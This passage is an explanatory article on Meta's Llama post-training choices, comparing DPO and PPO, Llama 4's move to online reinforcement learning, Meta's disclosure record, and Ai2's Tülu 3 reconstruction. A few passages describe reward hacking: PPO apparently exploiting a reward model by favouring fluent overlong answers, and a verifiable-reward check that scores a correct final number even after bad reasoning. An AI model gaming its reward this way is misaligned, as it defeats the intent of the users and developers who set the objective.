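How much lower depends on a detail missing from the report. If the added loss is a sum over the tokens of the answer, the difference is 0.2 × 15, or 3.0, which is far larger than the DPO loss. If it is an average over 284 tokens, the difference is about 0.01. At the start of training, the DPO loss pushes up the chosen answer's log probability with a strength of 0.05. A summed term would push four times as hard, while an averaged one would add about 1.4%. Someone trying to copy Llama 3 from the report would have to try both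 versions.

Meta's other change was to leave its chat format's special tokens, which mark who is speaking and where a message ends, out of the DPO loss. Both answers in a pair contain these tokens, so including them can push the probability of the same token up in one answer and down in the other. The team found that this could make the model repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly.

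The problem could arise from the marker that ends a message. Suppose the model gives this marker a probability of 0.9 after the rejected answer. Cutting that to 0.09 lowers the rejected answer's log probability by 2.3 nats, which reduces the loss without changing a word of the answer, but a model that has learned not to stop there will keep writing.

The team trained the reward model on all the preference pairs it had, but used mainly the most recent batches for DPO. It did this because the answers in those batches came from the best models of the previous round, which made them closer to what the model in training would write.

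### What Meta reported about PPO

Meta still used PPO for the first Llama 3 models, which it announced on 18 April (Meta, 2024). According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3*, their post-training combined SFT, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO, of which only DPO had not been used for Llama 2. In the announcement, as quoted in Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*, Meta credited PPO and DPO together with large gains in reasoning and coding. It explained that a model sometimes produces the right reasoning for a hard question without reliably selecting it, and that preference training improves the selection.

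Three months later, the report on the Llama 3.1 models described a post-training recipe without PPO. The team reported that it had explored on-policy algorithms such as PPO, but that DPO required less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests like IFEval, whose prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. The team also wrote in the introduction that reinforcement-learning algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale.

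Meta published no table or curve for the comparison. It also didn't report the size of the model in the test, the reward model that PPO used, or how much effort went into tuning PPO. The claim is good evidence of what a well-funded team decided after trying both algorithms, but weak evidence about how they compare in general.

The compute argument is easier to believe. PPO needs up to four models at once: the chat model, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that predicts the score an unfinished answer will get, so that the algorithm can tell whether the result was better than expected. One copy of a 405-billion-parameter model takes 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is more than ten 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. Four copies would take 3.2 terabytes, not counting what training itself needs to store. A team can use smaller reward and value models, but it still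 has to generate new answers throughout training. DPO needs no reward or value model and generates no answers during training.

Interconnects quoted an unnamed member of the Llama 3 post-training team who gave another, organisational reason. The loop of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO "not only performed best empirically", the team member said, but also made results reproducible and let people working on coding, maths and other areas work independently and feed their data into the same loop. If a coding team's new data makes the model better, everyone can see that the data was responsible, whereas a gain from a PPO run might come from the data, the reward model or the settings.

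Lambert concluded that outsiders shouldn't read too much into the choice of algorithm. He thought companies chose mainly for simplicity because their teams were still new. He also thought DPO was easier to scale, but that online reinforcement learning, in which the model generates new answers during training as it does with PPO, could ultimately produce better results.

### An academic method that Meta adopted

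Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced DPO in a paper posted in May 2023. They tested it on controlling the sentiment of movie reviews, summarising text and answering single questions, and reported results as good as PPO's or better. Their models had at most 6 billion parameters, and Llama 3's largest is nearly 70 times that size.

The method took about five months to catch on. In October 2023, Hugging Face released Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of preferences labelled by GPT-4. Zephyr showed that a small team could build a good chat model this way, without annotators or a reinforcement-learning system. Tülu 2 and Mistral's chat version of Mixtral also used DPO before Llama 3 came out.

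Alibaba's Qwen team also used DPO and reported that people preferred the models afterward, but that benchmark scores got worse. Lambert, who quoted this in the spring of 2024, said he had seen the same tradeoff several times in early experiments and suspected the data was responsible.

Meta followed outside researchers in adopting DPO, and it wasn't the first company to do so. Its report usefully confirmed that DPO worked at 405 billion parameters, and it described two fixes for problems the team had met, one of them adapted from other people's papers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much less complex than RLHF and more stable. The Llama 3 team gave the same reasons for choosing it, but these advantages were already clear from the 2023 DPO paper.

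### The evidence for PPO

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) set out to explain why ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO while academic benchmarks favoured DPO. It showed that DPO's loss can be minimised by models that PPO rules out. In its example, there are three possible answers, the reference model never gives the third, and the only preference data is one comparison in which the first answer beats the second. Any model that never gives the second answer minimises DPO's loss, even one that gives the third 90% of the time. PPO can't produce that model, because the KL penalty would be infinite.

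This proves only that such solutions exist, since training starts from the reference model and may never reach them. Xu and colleagues therefore ran a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible answers. For some answers that the preference data didn't cover, DPO raised the probability well above the reference model's, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's learned reward model also overrated some of these answers, but the penalty kept their probabilities low.

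They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the Peking University team's helpfulness and safety comparisons. The model had first learned from Alpaca's data, so its answers looked unlike the ones in the preference pairs. Simple DPO raised the share of safe answers from 41.6% to just 55.4%, while PPO raised it to 99.5%. Changing the starting model and the data brought DPO closer:

- Fine-tuning first on safe answers from the preference dataset raised the share to 71.8%.
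- Generating new answers with the current model, labelling them with a reward model and running DPO again raised it to 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two.

The rounds made the model safe, but its helpfulness score remained far below PPO's. The table shows these results and those on two sets of competitive programming problems. For the programming problems, the team used a 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, Meta's model for code, and rewarded programs that passed test cases.

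| | Before preference training | DPO | DPO in rounds | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness compared with the Peking team's model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, hardest problems solved in 5 attempts | 3.9% | – | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests, problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

On ordinary dialogue the gap was smaller. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's answers beat DPO's on 42% of prompts, lost on 30%, and tied on the rest. Against DPO trained in rounds, PPO won on 36% of prompts and lost on 28%.

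Xu and colleagues' programming experiments show that DPO does badly when it learns mostly from other people's code, but they are weaker evidence about DPO on a model's own answers. They reported that the model wrote many meaningless snippets after DPO on CodeContests, where the preference pairs came from programs in the dataset. The version in rounds had a related problem. The researchers sampled five programs per problem from the model and, if none worked, used a correct program from the dataset as the chosen answer. The starting model solved only 3.9% of the hardest APPS test problems in five attempts, so if the training problems were nearly as hard, most of the chosen answers still came from the dataset.

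PPO also needed a lot of work to do well. Xu and colleagues started with a standard version and added three changes, measuring the share of introductory APPS problems that the 34-billion model solved:

| Version | Introductory problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 38.6% |
| Standard PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0% |
| + normalised advantages | 38.1% |
| + large batches | 42.3% |
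| + slowly updated reference model | 44.4% |

An advantage is how much better or worse an answer did than expected, and normalising rescales these amounts within each batch. A team that stopped at the second row would have concluded that PPO halves a model's coding ability. The gains also depended on model size. With 7 billion parameters, even tuned PPO did slightly worse on APPS than no reinforcement learning.

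Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a closer comparison of the kind a chat-model developer would want. Lambert was one of the co-authors. They started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model, took five public preference datasets of up to about 61,000 examples each, and trained one model with DPO and one with PPO on every dataset. PPO learned its reward model from the same labels that DPO used directly. They then ran 11 benchmarks and averaged the difference over the datasets:

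| Skill | PPO score minus DPO score |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |
| Average | +0.7 |

PPO's overall advantage over DPO was statistically significant but small. The choice of data mattered much more. Across 14 datasets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before any preference training. With the 13-billion-parameter model, PPO's best score was 62.8, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model, against 61.0 for the best DPO model. PPO also scored higher when the team started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with 65.8 against 64.1 for DPO. (One sentence in the paper reverses this result, but the paper's own figures favour PPO.) PPO was less predictable, however. When the researchers changed the mixture of training prompts for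 the Llama 3 model, the PPO score fell to 58.9, lower than before preference training.

### How Meta and the academics could both be right

The academic evidence doesn't contradict Meta's claim, which was about instruction following. Ivison and colleagues found almost no difference between PPO and DPO in that category, which combines three tests. PPO was 3.4 points ahead on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the answers, and it tended to do better on the older version of AlpacaEval too. Because the category came out nearly level, PPO must have been roughly three points or more behind on the third test, IFEval. Ivison and colleagues also noticed that training for longer with PPO kept raising AlpacaEval scores but lowered scores on IFEval and GSM8k, a set of school maths problems.

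Meta's finding on IFEval makes sense if PPO was exploiting the reward model. A reward model trained on preferences may score a fluent 500-word answer above a plain one that stays within the user's 300-word limit. PPO samples new answers and searches for high scores, so it finds such mistakes more readily than DPO. IFEval checks instructions like word limits with a program, which would catch the overlong answers. The finding is plausible even without a table to support it, but it doesn't extend to coding or reasoning, where PPO did better in both academic studies.

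Meta's DPO also had better data than the academics' did. Critics of DPO usually object that the preference pairs come from models unlike the one being trained. Meta reduced that mismatch by collecting new comparisons in every round. Three months earlier, Xu and colleagues had advised developers to do almost the same thing, carefully annotating the current model's answers before each new round of DPO. The academics' own experiments either kept the mismatch or used a reward model as the annotator.

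Another difference is that Meta used its reward model before DPO, to select answers for SFT by rejection sampling. Llama 3 therefore already had some of the gains PPO could have provided. Neither academic comparison put rejection sampling before DPO. PPO's gain after such a step could easily be smaller than the 0.7 points that Ivison and colleagues measured, and Meta would have had to run PPO on a 405-billion-parameter model to get it.

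Differences in tuning could account for the rest. Xu and colleagues specialised in reinforcement learning and spent much of their paper finding the settings that made PPO work. Meta had experience with PPO from Llama 2, but settings that suit a 70-billion-parameter model may not suit one almost six times as large, and each failed run uses more compute. When two methods perform about equally well, a team with a deadline will usually choose the one that works on the first attempt.

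Researchers haven't settled how DPO compares with RLHF. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) is about the difference between the two, and it cites a 2026 conference paper titled *Why DPO is a misspecified estimator and how to fix it*.

### The return to online reinforcement learning

Less than nine months after the Llama 3 report, Meta changed the order of its post-training steps. *The Llama 4 herd*, a blog post dated 5 April 2025, reports that Meta post-trained Llama 4 Maverick, its main chat model at the time, with light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Meta explained that SFT and DPO can "over-constrain the model", which restricts exploration during reinforcement learning and lowers accuracy, particularly in reasoning, coding and maths.

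Online methods can only reward answers that the model samples. If SFT has taught the model to solve every equation in one way, it will rarely try another, so a better method goes unrewarded. For this reason, Meta had Llama models label its SFT data by difficulty and removed more than half of it as too easy. For Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters that was still in training, Meta removed 95%.

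During the reinforcement-learning stage, Meta alternated between training the model and using it to filter the prompts, keeping those of medium or high difficulty. The final DPO stage dealt with what Meta called corner cases in response quality. Meta credited online reinforcement learning with a "step change in performance", but it did not report separate scores for the stages or publish a technical report like the one for Llama 3.

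The new order is only partly a reversal. Ivison and colleagues had found that PPO beat DPO in reasoning and coding and matched it in instruction following. Meta now used online reinforcement learning mainly for reasoning and coding, and DPO to polish the answers. Meta also reported that it had to vary the system instructions during Behemoth's reinforcement learning to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions, which fits the Llama 3 team's experience with IFEval.

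Meta also built a new reinforcement learning system for Behemoth. In earlier systems, each group of GPUs had to hold all the models that reinforcement learning needs. The new system placed different models on separate GPUs and ran them asynchronously, so that a slow step in one needn't hold up the others. Meta claimed that training was about ten times as efficient as with previous generations. If that is even roughly right, one of the Llama 3 team's main objections to reinforcement learning, that it was hard to scale, reflected Meta's software in 2024 rather than a lasting limit of the method.

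Outside Meta, much of the work on online reinforcement learning moved to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in February 2024 and later used for DeepSeek-R1. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average, so it doesn't need PPO's value model. Suppose a program checks four answers to a maths problem and gives 1 to the only correct one and 0 to the others. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct answer more probable and the wrong ones less probable, and the updated model generates the next group.

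GRPO therefore has much of the breadth of Llama 3's rejection sampling, since it samples several answers per prompt, and the depth of PPO. It also learns from wrong answers. But if all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Meta didn't name the algorithm it used for Llama 4, but it ran into the same problem and filtered out prompts with zero advantage while training Behemoth.

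### Did the Llama 3 report slow this down?

Llama 3 arguably gave other developers a good reason to delay building reinforcement-learning systems. Its post-training recipe was the best documented of 2024, and Meta, which could afford any method, reported that DPO had beaten PPO. RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* summarizes the Llama 3 pipeline as having no online reinforcement learning and using a reward model only for filtering.

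The dates give little evidence of a delay in research. Lambert was already writing in the spring of 2024 that "a ton of papers" had found online data important for the best results, and he expected this to be perhaps the biggest RLHF story of the year. Both studies that favoured PPO were out before July, as was DeepSeek's paper introducing GRPO. These researchers could continue without Meta's support, and the Llama 3 report had too little evidence to refute them.

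A delay in practice is more plausible, though hard to separate from the effect of DPO's practical advantages. The Allen Institute for AI is the best test case because several of its researchers had co-written the study that recommended PPO in June 2024. Its Tülu 3 recipe, released that November, used DPO for preferences and then added RLVR. The Llama 3 report might have encouraged the choice of DPO, but the June study had already listed DPO's advantages in compute, speed and engineering effort and put the average benefit of PPO at less than one point.

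The report could also have encouraged people to use online methods. Six rounds of new comparisons, each on the latest model's answers, are closer to online training than a single pass over a fixed dataset. But the shift in 2025 was mostly to RLVR, and DeepSeek-R1 is a better explanation for that than anything Meta published. R1 publicly demonstrated large gains from online reinforcement learning in maths and coding, where Meta's report had not compared DPO with PPO.

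## What the reports left out

Meta's evidence that DPO beat PPO takes up one sentence of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The report gives DPO's settings in more detail than the reason for choosing it. A company can disclose a training recipe at five levels, and each is useful for something different:

- Naming the method tells outsiders what to try.
- Giving the settings, such as learning rates and batch sizes, lets them copy the method.
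- Giving the data lets them repeat the training.
- Giving the comparison behind a choice lets them judge whether it would suit their own model.
- Giving what failed can save them from making the same mistake.

### How far each report goes

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Named | Named |
| Settings | Nearly complete for SFT, the reward models and PPO, but no K for rejection sampling | Main settings for SFT, rejection sampling and DPO, but no batch sizes |
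| Data | Number of examples and average lengths | Mostly percentages and average lengths |
| Comparison | Figures for some choices, such as the margin | Mostly a statement of which option won |
| Failures | Several, mostly without figures | Several, mostly without figures |

Meta gave its most complete settings for Llama 2's PPO stage. Touvron and colleagues listed the KL penalty, the 20% limit, the optimizer, a constant learning rate of one millionth, and batches of 512 split into groups of 64, with one update per group. They also reported that the software spreading the model across many GPUs made generating answers about 20 times slower, until they gathered the full weights on each machine before generation began. Anyone with the same prompts and reward models could run something very close to Meta's PPO.

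In the Llama 2 report, Touvron and colleagues wrote that their results "notably improved" when they replaced millions of examples from outside datasets with fewer, better ones from their own vendors. They also found that the choice of annotation vendor could markedly affect the final model. They gave no figures for either claim and named no vendors, so the finding about vendors is a useful warning but doesn't help anyone choose one.

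Missing comparisons matter because companies don't always choose a method on the evidence. In *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, Taylor, who led Meta's reasoning team, told Lambert that the choice often depends on practicality, politics, or the preference of whichever researcher is in charge. He advised people not to copy something just because it is in a big lab's paper. If Meta had published the scores for PPO and DPO, readers could have seen how much of the choice rested on results.

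Both reports are fairly candid about failures. Besides the loss of rhyme in Llama 2 and the 405B model that couldn't learn from its own output, the Llama 3 team reported that SFT on short conversations badly damaged the model's handling of long documents. Mixing in 0.1% of long synthetic examples gave the best balance between performance on short and long contexts. The report has no chart to support that figure, but anyone fine-tuning a long-context model can still use the advice.

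The Llama 2 report leaves out a disagreement within Meta. Taylor told Lambert that, just after ChatGPT came out, many senior people at Meta thought reinforcement learning was a dead end and wanted to use only SFT. He felt the Llama 2 results had largely vindicated those who favored reinforcement learning. That history would have helped outside groups having the same argument.

### What Meta kept

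Meta released neither of Llama 2's reward models. The omission mattered because Touvron and colleagues had called reward-model accuracy "one of the most important proxies" for the chat model's final performance. Lambert wrote at the time that this made him even more annoyed that nobody was releasing a strong reward model for others to study. With the reward models, outsiders could have rerun rejection sampling from the public base weights, searched for bad answers that the reward models overrated, and checked results that depend on reward-model scores, such as the finding that extra safety data left average helpfulness unchanged.

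Meta also kept its written answers and preference comparisons private, apart from a few printed examples. An appendix to the Llama 2 report summarises the instructions for writing answers and describes the tests annotators had to pass, but Meta didn't publish its full guidelines. The preference data is therefore only partly described, because the guidelines define what counts as a better answer. If they favour thorough answers, annotators will pick longer ones and the chat model will become wordier. An outsider who sees a wordy model can't tell whether the instructions, the annotators or the reward model caused it.

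The other large gap is the pretraining data, whose sources neither report lists. Touvron and colleagues described the Llama 2 corpus as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". They sampled the most factual sources more heavily and excluded sites with a lot of personal information. They also published measurements of the corpus, such as the share of documents that a classifier rated as probably toxic (about 0.2%). The Llama 3 team explained its cleaning in much more detail, including a rule that removed any line appearing more than six times in a group of 30 million documents. It also gave the final mix, which was roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% maths and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text.

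Meta had been more open in its February 2023 paper on the original LLaMA, which named each source and its share of the training data.

### From counts to percentages

The Llama 2 report gives the size of Meta's preference dataset batch by batch. The equivalent table in the Llama 3 report gives each category's share of the comparisons but no total. The SFT table also gives shares without a total, so readers can't tell from the report how much Meta's post-training data grew between the two generations.

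The Llama 3 report doesn't give the total number of SFT examples, which could plausibly be anywhere from one million to twenty million. The team generated over 2.7 million synthetic coding examples, and code made up 14.89% of the SFT data. If the final dataset contained all of those examples and no other code, it would have had about 18 million examples. But the team used some sources several times and only part of others, and the 2.7 million may cover several rounds. The team also reported that SFT took 8,500 to 9,000 steps, but we would need to know how many examples it used per step to calculate the total.

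The team was also less open about its safety results, since it didn't name the competing models. This is a reasonable way to avoid accusing a rival on evidence nobody can check, but readers can't tell which systems are being ranked.

The Llama 3 report discloses less than the Llama 2 report about the scale of Meta's post-training methods, but more about the methods themselves. It describes how Meta produced and filtered synthetic data in detail that the Llama 2 report lacks, partly because Llama 2 used much less of it.

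### What the preference data may have cost

Meta hasn't published what it spent on annotation, so the widely quoted figures are guesses. In an update to his post on the Llama 2 release, Lambert says his estimate was off by a factor of two because he had counted prompts instead of comparisons. The post still gives several figures, from "$8million+" to about $25 million, all of which assume that Meta paid roughly the market rate. That range works out to about $6 to $18 for each of the 1.4 million comparisons.

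For Llama 3.1, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Meta had probably spent "$10-20 million plus" on preference data. He based this on the Llama 2 numbers and rumours, and said it covered only the final model and might leave out experiments. Meta didn't publish the number of comparisons, so nobody can do even a rough check by multiplying that number by a plausible price. The closest thing to a first-hand figure is Scialom's recollection that he had millions of dollars for annotation when he started on Llama 2.

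These figures are good enough to show that a university laboratory couldn't have paid for the same data, but too rough for any comparison between Llama 2 and Llama 3.

### What came out in court and on a leaderboard

Some of the missing information about pretraining came out because authors sued. Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden filed *Kadrey v. Meta* on 7 July 2023, eleven days before Meta released Llama 2. They relied on the LLaMA paper, which listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, among the model's training data. In documents that became public in January 2025, Meta employees discussed using LibGen, a large pirate library. According to one memo, Meta's AI team had permission to use it after someone escalated the question to "MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg. In June 2025 the judge ruled, based on the evidence the plaintiffs had presented, that training on their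 books was fair use.

The lawsuit came too late to explain why the Llama 2 report left out its sources, because the report must have been almost finished by then. But Meta's lawyers could have seen the risk earlier. Taylor recalled that Meta's leadership had stopped his earlier project, Papers with Code, from hosting models because of the legal risk. The case gives every company a reason not to list its sources, since Meta's own list became evidence against it.

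The other disclosure is about how Meta chose which chat model to present to the public. Chatbot Arena ranks models by showing users two anonymous answers and asking which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score will tend to overstate how good its model is. For example, if 27 variants are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average.

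Meta's Llama 4 announcement quoted an Arena score for an experimental chat version of its Maverick model. The version people could download was different and later ranked much lower. This doesn't show that Meta did the same for Llama 2 or Llama 3, but a description of SFT, rejection sampling and DPO can leave out an important final step, choosing among finished models.

### What Meta published after Llama 3

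Meta published a long blog post and a model card for Llama 4 but no technical report, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out. The blog post includes almost none of the settings that made the earlier reports useful for copying Meta's methods. The model card did disclose one important change in training data. Meta trained Llama 2 without data from its own products, but trained Llama 4 partly on public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with Meta's assistant.

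Meta released Muse Spark, its first new model in a year, in April 2026 with closed weights. According to *Life After Llama*, people could use it free in Meta's app, and selected partners had a preview of the API. Meta also published a technical blog post and benchmark results, Fortune (2026) reported. In July, it announced an upgraded version in another blog post, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*. Meta hasn't given up open weights altogether, since it released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer in August, as the Hindustan Times reported that month.

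EU law now requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and Meta has done so for Muse Spark. *Muse Spark* (2026), an evaluation of that summary by AIAL at Trinity College Dublin, gave it 72 out of 100 for transparency but only 48 for usefulness. Such a summary covers the training data rather than the training method, so it wouldn't replace the post-training sections of the Llama reports.

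### Meta's transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities produce, scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Meta has appeared in all three editions:

| Edition | Meta's score | Average score | Companies scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 54 | 37 | 10 |
| May 2024 | 60 | 58 | 14 |
| December 2025 | 31 | 40 | 13 |

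*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) ranked Meta last of the six companies that had appeared in every edition. Meta had ranked first in 2023 with Llama 2. Stanford HAI links the drop to the missing Llama 4 report.

The editions aren't directly comparable, because the researchers relied on public information in 2023, asked companies to submit their own reports in 2024, and rewrote the indicators for 2025. Comparing Meta with the average partly corrects for this, though the group of companies also changed. Meta was 17 points above the average in 2023, 2 points above it in 2024 and about 9 below it in 2025. Its own score rose between 2023 and 2024, but it lost most of its lead over the average because the other companies caught up. A lack of cooperation with the researchers doesn't explain Meta's drop in 2025, since Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive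 assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists it among the seven companies that submitted their own reports.

The index also covers little about post-training recipes. Only three of the 2025 indicators concern training methods, and they cover whether a company discloses its training stages, the objective of each stage and its code. A company could publish every PPO setting without raising its score. The index never scored the Llama 3 report, because the 2024 edition came out two months before it and the 2025 edition assessed Llama 4. No newer edition had appeared by October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) was still reporting the 2025 results.

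Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, warned in 2023 against treating Meta's score as the target. The Decoder quoted him as saying that companies should aim for 80, 90 or even 100. In 2025, IBM scored 95 and was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it.

### Is a recipe without the data worth having?

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) wanted developers to publish enough for others to judge the risks. This included how developers selected and trained annotators, what kind of feedback the annotators gave, how developers fitted and tested the reward model, and what red-teaming found. The Llama 2 report covers these items quite well. It falls short mainly on pretraining data, which Casper and colleagues also wanted developers to describe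 because it can introduce biases.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a stricter standard for open-source AI. Its 2024 definition requires the weights, the code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Neither Llama 2 nor Llama 3 comes close to meeting it, and few of their rivals do any better. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe the definition requires. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that companies rarely publish their training code either.

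The best argument for demanding the data as well as the method is that a method without its data is nearly impossible to refute. If an academic group finds that PPO beats DPO, Meta can always answer that its data was fresher or its model larger. In the summer of 2023, Lambert's team at Hugging Face worked with the annotation company Scale AI to collect preferences every week and retrain its models, much as Meta had described. The team saw no clear improvement, and Lambert said that "we just didn't really know what we were doing". The cause may have been a small budget, a missing detail or a mistake, and the team couldn't tell which from the Llama 2 report.

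Meta argues that partial disclosure still saves other people a great deal of work. For example, Touvron and colleagues pointed out that nobody else would need to repeat the pretraining, which took 3.3 million GPU-hours for all four sizes of Llama 2, or about $6.6 million at $2 an hour. By Lambert's estimates, the preference data, which Meta did not release, may have cost more than the pretraining.

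Confirming that a method works is also valuable. Lambert wrote that Meta had shown that many techniques its competitors were only rumoured to use actually worked. A group with one chance to train a model benefits a lot from knowing that repeated rounds of post-training are worth the trouble, even if it has to find its own settings. Meta's defenders seem to be right on this point, since the alternative in 2023 was usually no account at all.

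Taylor asked Lambert whether outsiders would gain more from the weights of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model or from all the code used to train Llama 3. Lambert chose the code. He is probably right about people who study post-training, who could have learned from a few lines of that code whether the extra SFT loss in Llama 3's DPO stage was a sum or an average. Most users would surely gain more from the weights, because they want a working model and couldn't afford to run the training.

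## Open reconstructions of the Llama 3 recipe

Nobody outside Meta can replicate Llama 3's post-training, because a replication needs the same data and steps, and Meta didn't release the data. Outsiders can instead attempt a reconstruction, which aims for the same performance with a public recipe, using different data and steps where necessary. A successful reconstruction shows that a public recipe can reach that performance, but not which parts of Meta's recipe mattered.

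The most thorough attempt is Tülu 3 (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, released on 21 November 2024. The team started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and compared its results with Llama 3.1 Instruct, the chat models Meta had trained from the same bases, so differences in the scores come from post-training. The team also released its data, code and intermediate checkpoints.

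### Prompts and answers

The Tülu 3 team began with public datasets and kept those that were varied, had clear licences, or covered a skill it wanted to improve. To fill the gaps, it took about 250,000 persona descriptions from Tencent's collection and had GPT-4o write a maths problem, a coding problem or a precise instruction to suit each one. The final SFT mix has 939,344 prompts, 57% of them from public sources. The team kept existing answers if a person or a leading model had written them, and used GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write most of the others. Much of the SFT data is therefore distilled from closed models, whereas Meta mostly used its own models.

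To choose the mix, the team first trained a specialist model for each skill, which gave a rough upper limit for each score. It then combined the datasets and adjusted them until the general model came closer to those limits. Afterwards it removed one kind of data at a time from the 8-billion-parameter model's mix:

- Without the maths data, the score on GSM8K fell from 76.2 to 64.1.
- Without the persona data, the score on IFEval fell from 72.8 to 53.6.
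- Without the safety data, the safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, and most other scores hardly moved.

The last result supports Meta's finding for Llama 2 that safety data leaves average helpfulness about the same. It comes from public benchmarks, whereas Meta relied on its own reward models.

The team also tested model averaging, which Meta had used for Llama 3 without reporting the gain. Averaging two 8-billion-parameter models trained with different random seeds but otherwise identical settings gave a score of 60.2, against 60.1 for the better single model. At 70 billion parameters, the averaged model scored 72.5 and the best single model 72.6, so the team used single models. Meta averaged models whose training data and settings also differed, which may help more.

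Benchmark scores mean little if the training data contains the test questions. The team counted a test question as leaked if more than half of its tokens were in eight-token sequences that also appeared in a single training prompt. Based on this check, the team removed 11.3% of one public maths dataset.

### Preferences without annotators

Tülu 3 uses no new human comparisons. The team followed the UltraFeedback method. Four models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The team used the answer with the highest average as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. For some prompts, one of the answers came from the Tülu 3 SFT model, which makes those pairs on-policy data.

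This produced 354,192 preference pairs. The team used 271,409 of them for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model. It labelled only 19,444 of the full set as on-policy, even though it found in its own tests that including such pairs improved the average score. Llama 3's annotators, by contrast, compared answers from Meta's own recent models in every round.

When the team recombined the answers to the same 64,000 prompts into 383,000 pairs, the model did no better than with 64,000 pairs, so new prompts helped more than extra pairs. The choice of judge hardly mattered. Models trained on labels from five different judges averaged between 56.6 and 57.3, and the one trained on Llama 3.1 405B's labels came within 0.1 points of the one trained on GPT-4o's.

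The team trained with a variant of DPO that divides each answer's log ratio by the answer's length. With $\beta$ at 5, the ratio for a 50-token answer has a weight of 0.1, the $\beta$ Meta used for Llama 3, and the ratio for a 500-token answer has a weight of 0.01. The change is meant to reduce the bias towards long answers that both people and models show when judging answers.

In early trials, this variant was the only algorithm that beat the SFT starting score of 55.7. It scored 57.3 with its best setting, against 55.5 for PPO, 55.2 for standard DPO and 52.9 for SimPO. But it scored 46.8 with its worst setting, so the settings mattered more than the algorithm. The team also tried six settings for this variant but only one for standard DPO.

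In a later comparison, PPO came close to DPO's average, although the team hadn't tuned PPO's reward model. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. This independently supports one of Meta's two arguments for DPO, that it needs less compute.

### Rewarding answers that a program can check

After DPO, the team added a stage that Llama 3 didn't have. It called the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It replaces the reward model with a program that decides whether an answer is correct:

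$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

PPO then maximises this reward minus the usual KL penalty. Suppose the prompt is "A baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells 70 rolls. How many are left?" The model writes out its working, and the program compares the last number in the answer with the stored solution, 26. If that number is 26, the answer gets a reward of 10. If it is 36, the reward is 0. If both answers have a log ratio of 20 and $\beta$ is 0.05, as it was for the 8-billion-parameter model, the penalty is 1 for each, and the totals are 9 and −1.

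The check tests only whether the last number in an answer exactly matches the correct one. An answer that reaches 26 through bad reasoning still scores 10, while "There are 26 rolls left from the 12 trays" scores 0 because its last number is 12.

The team used 29,946 prompts: 7,473 school maths problems from GSM8K, 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, and 14,973 instructions with constraints that a program can test. Others had already rewarded models for correct maths answers or working code, and Lambert and colleagues didn't claim to have invented the principle. They extended it to precise instructions and made it one stage in training a general assistant. They also tried adding a reward model's score to the verified reward, but the results were worse and noisier.

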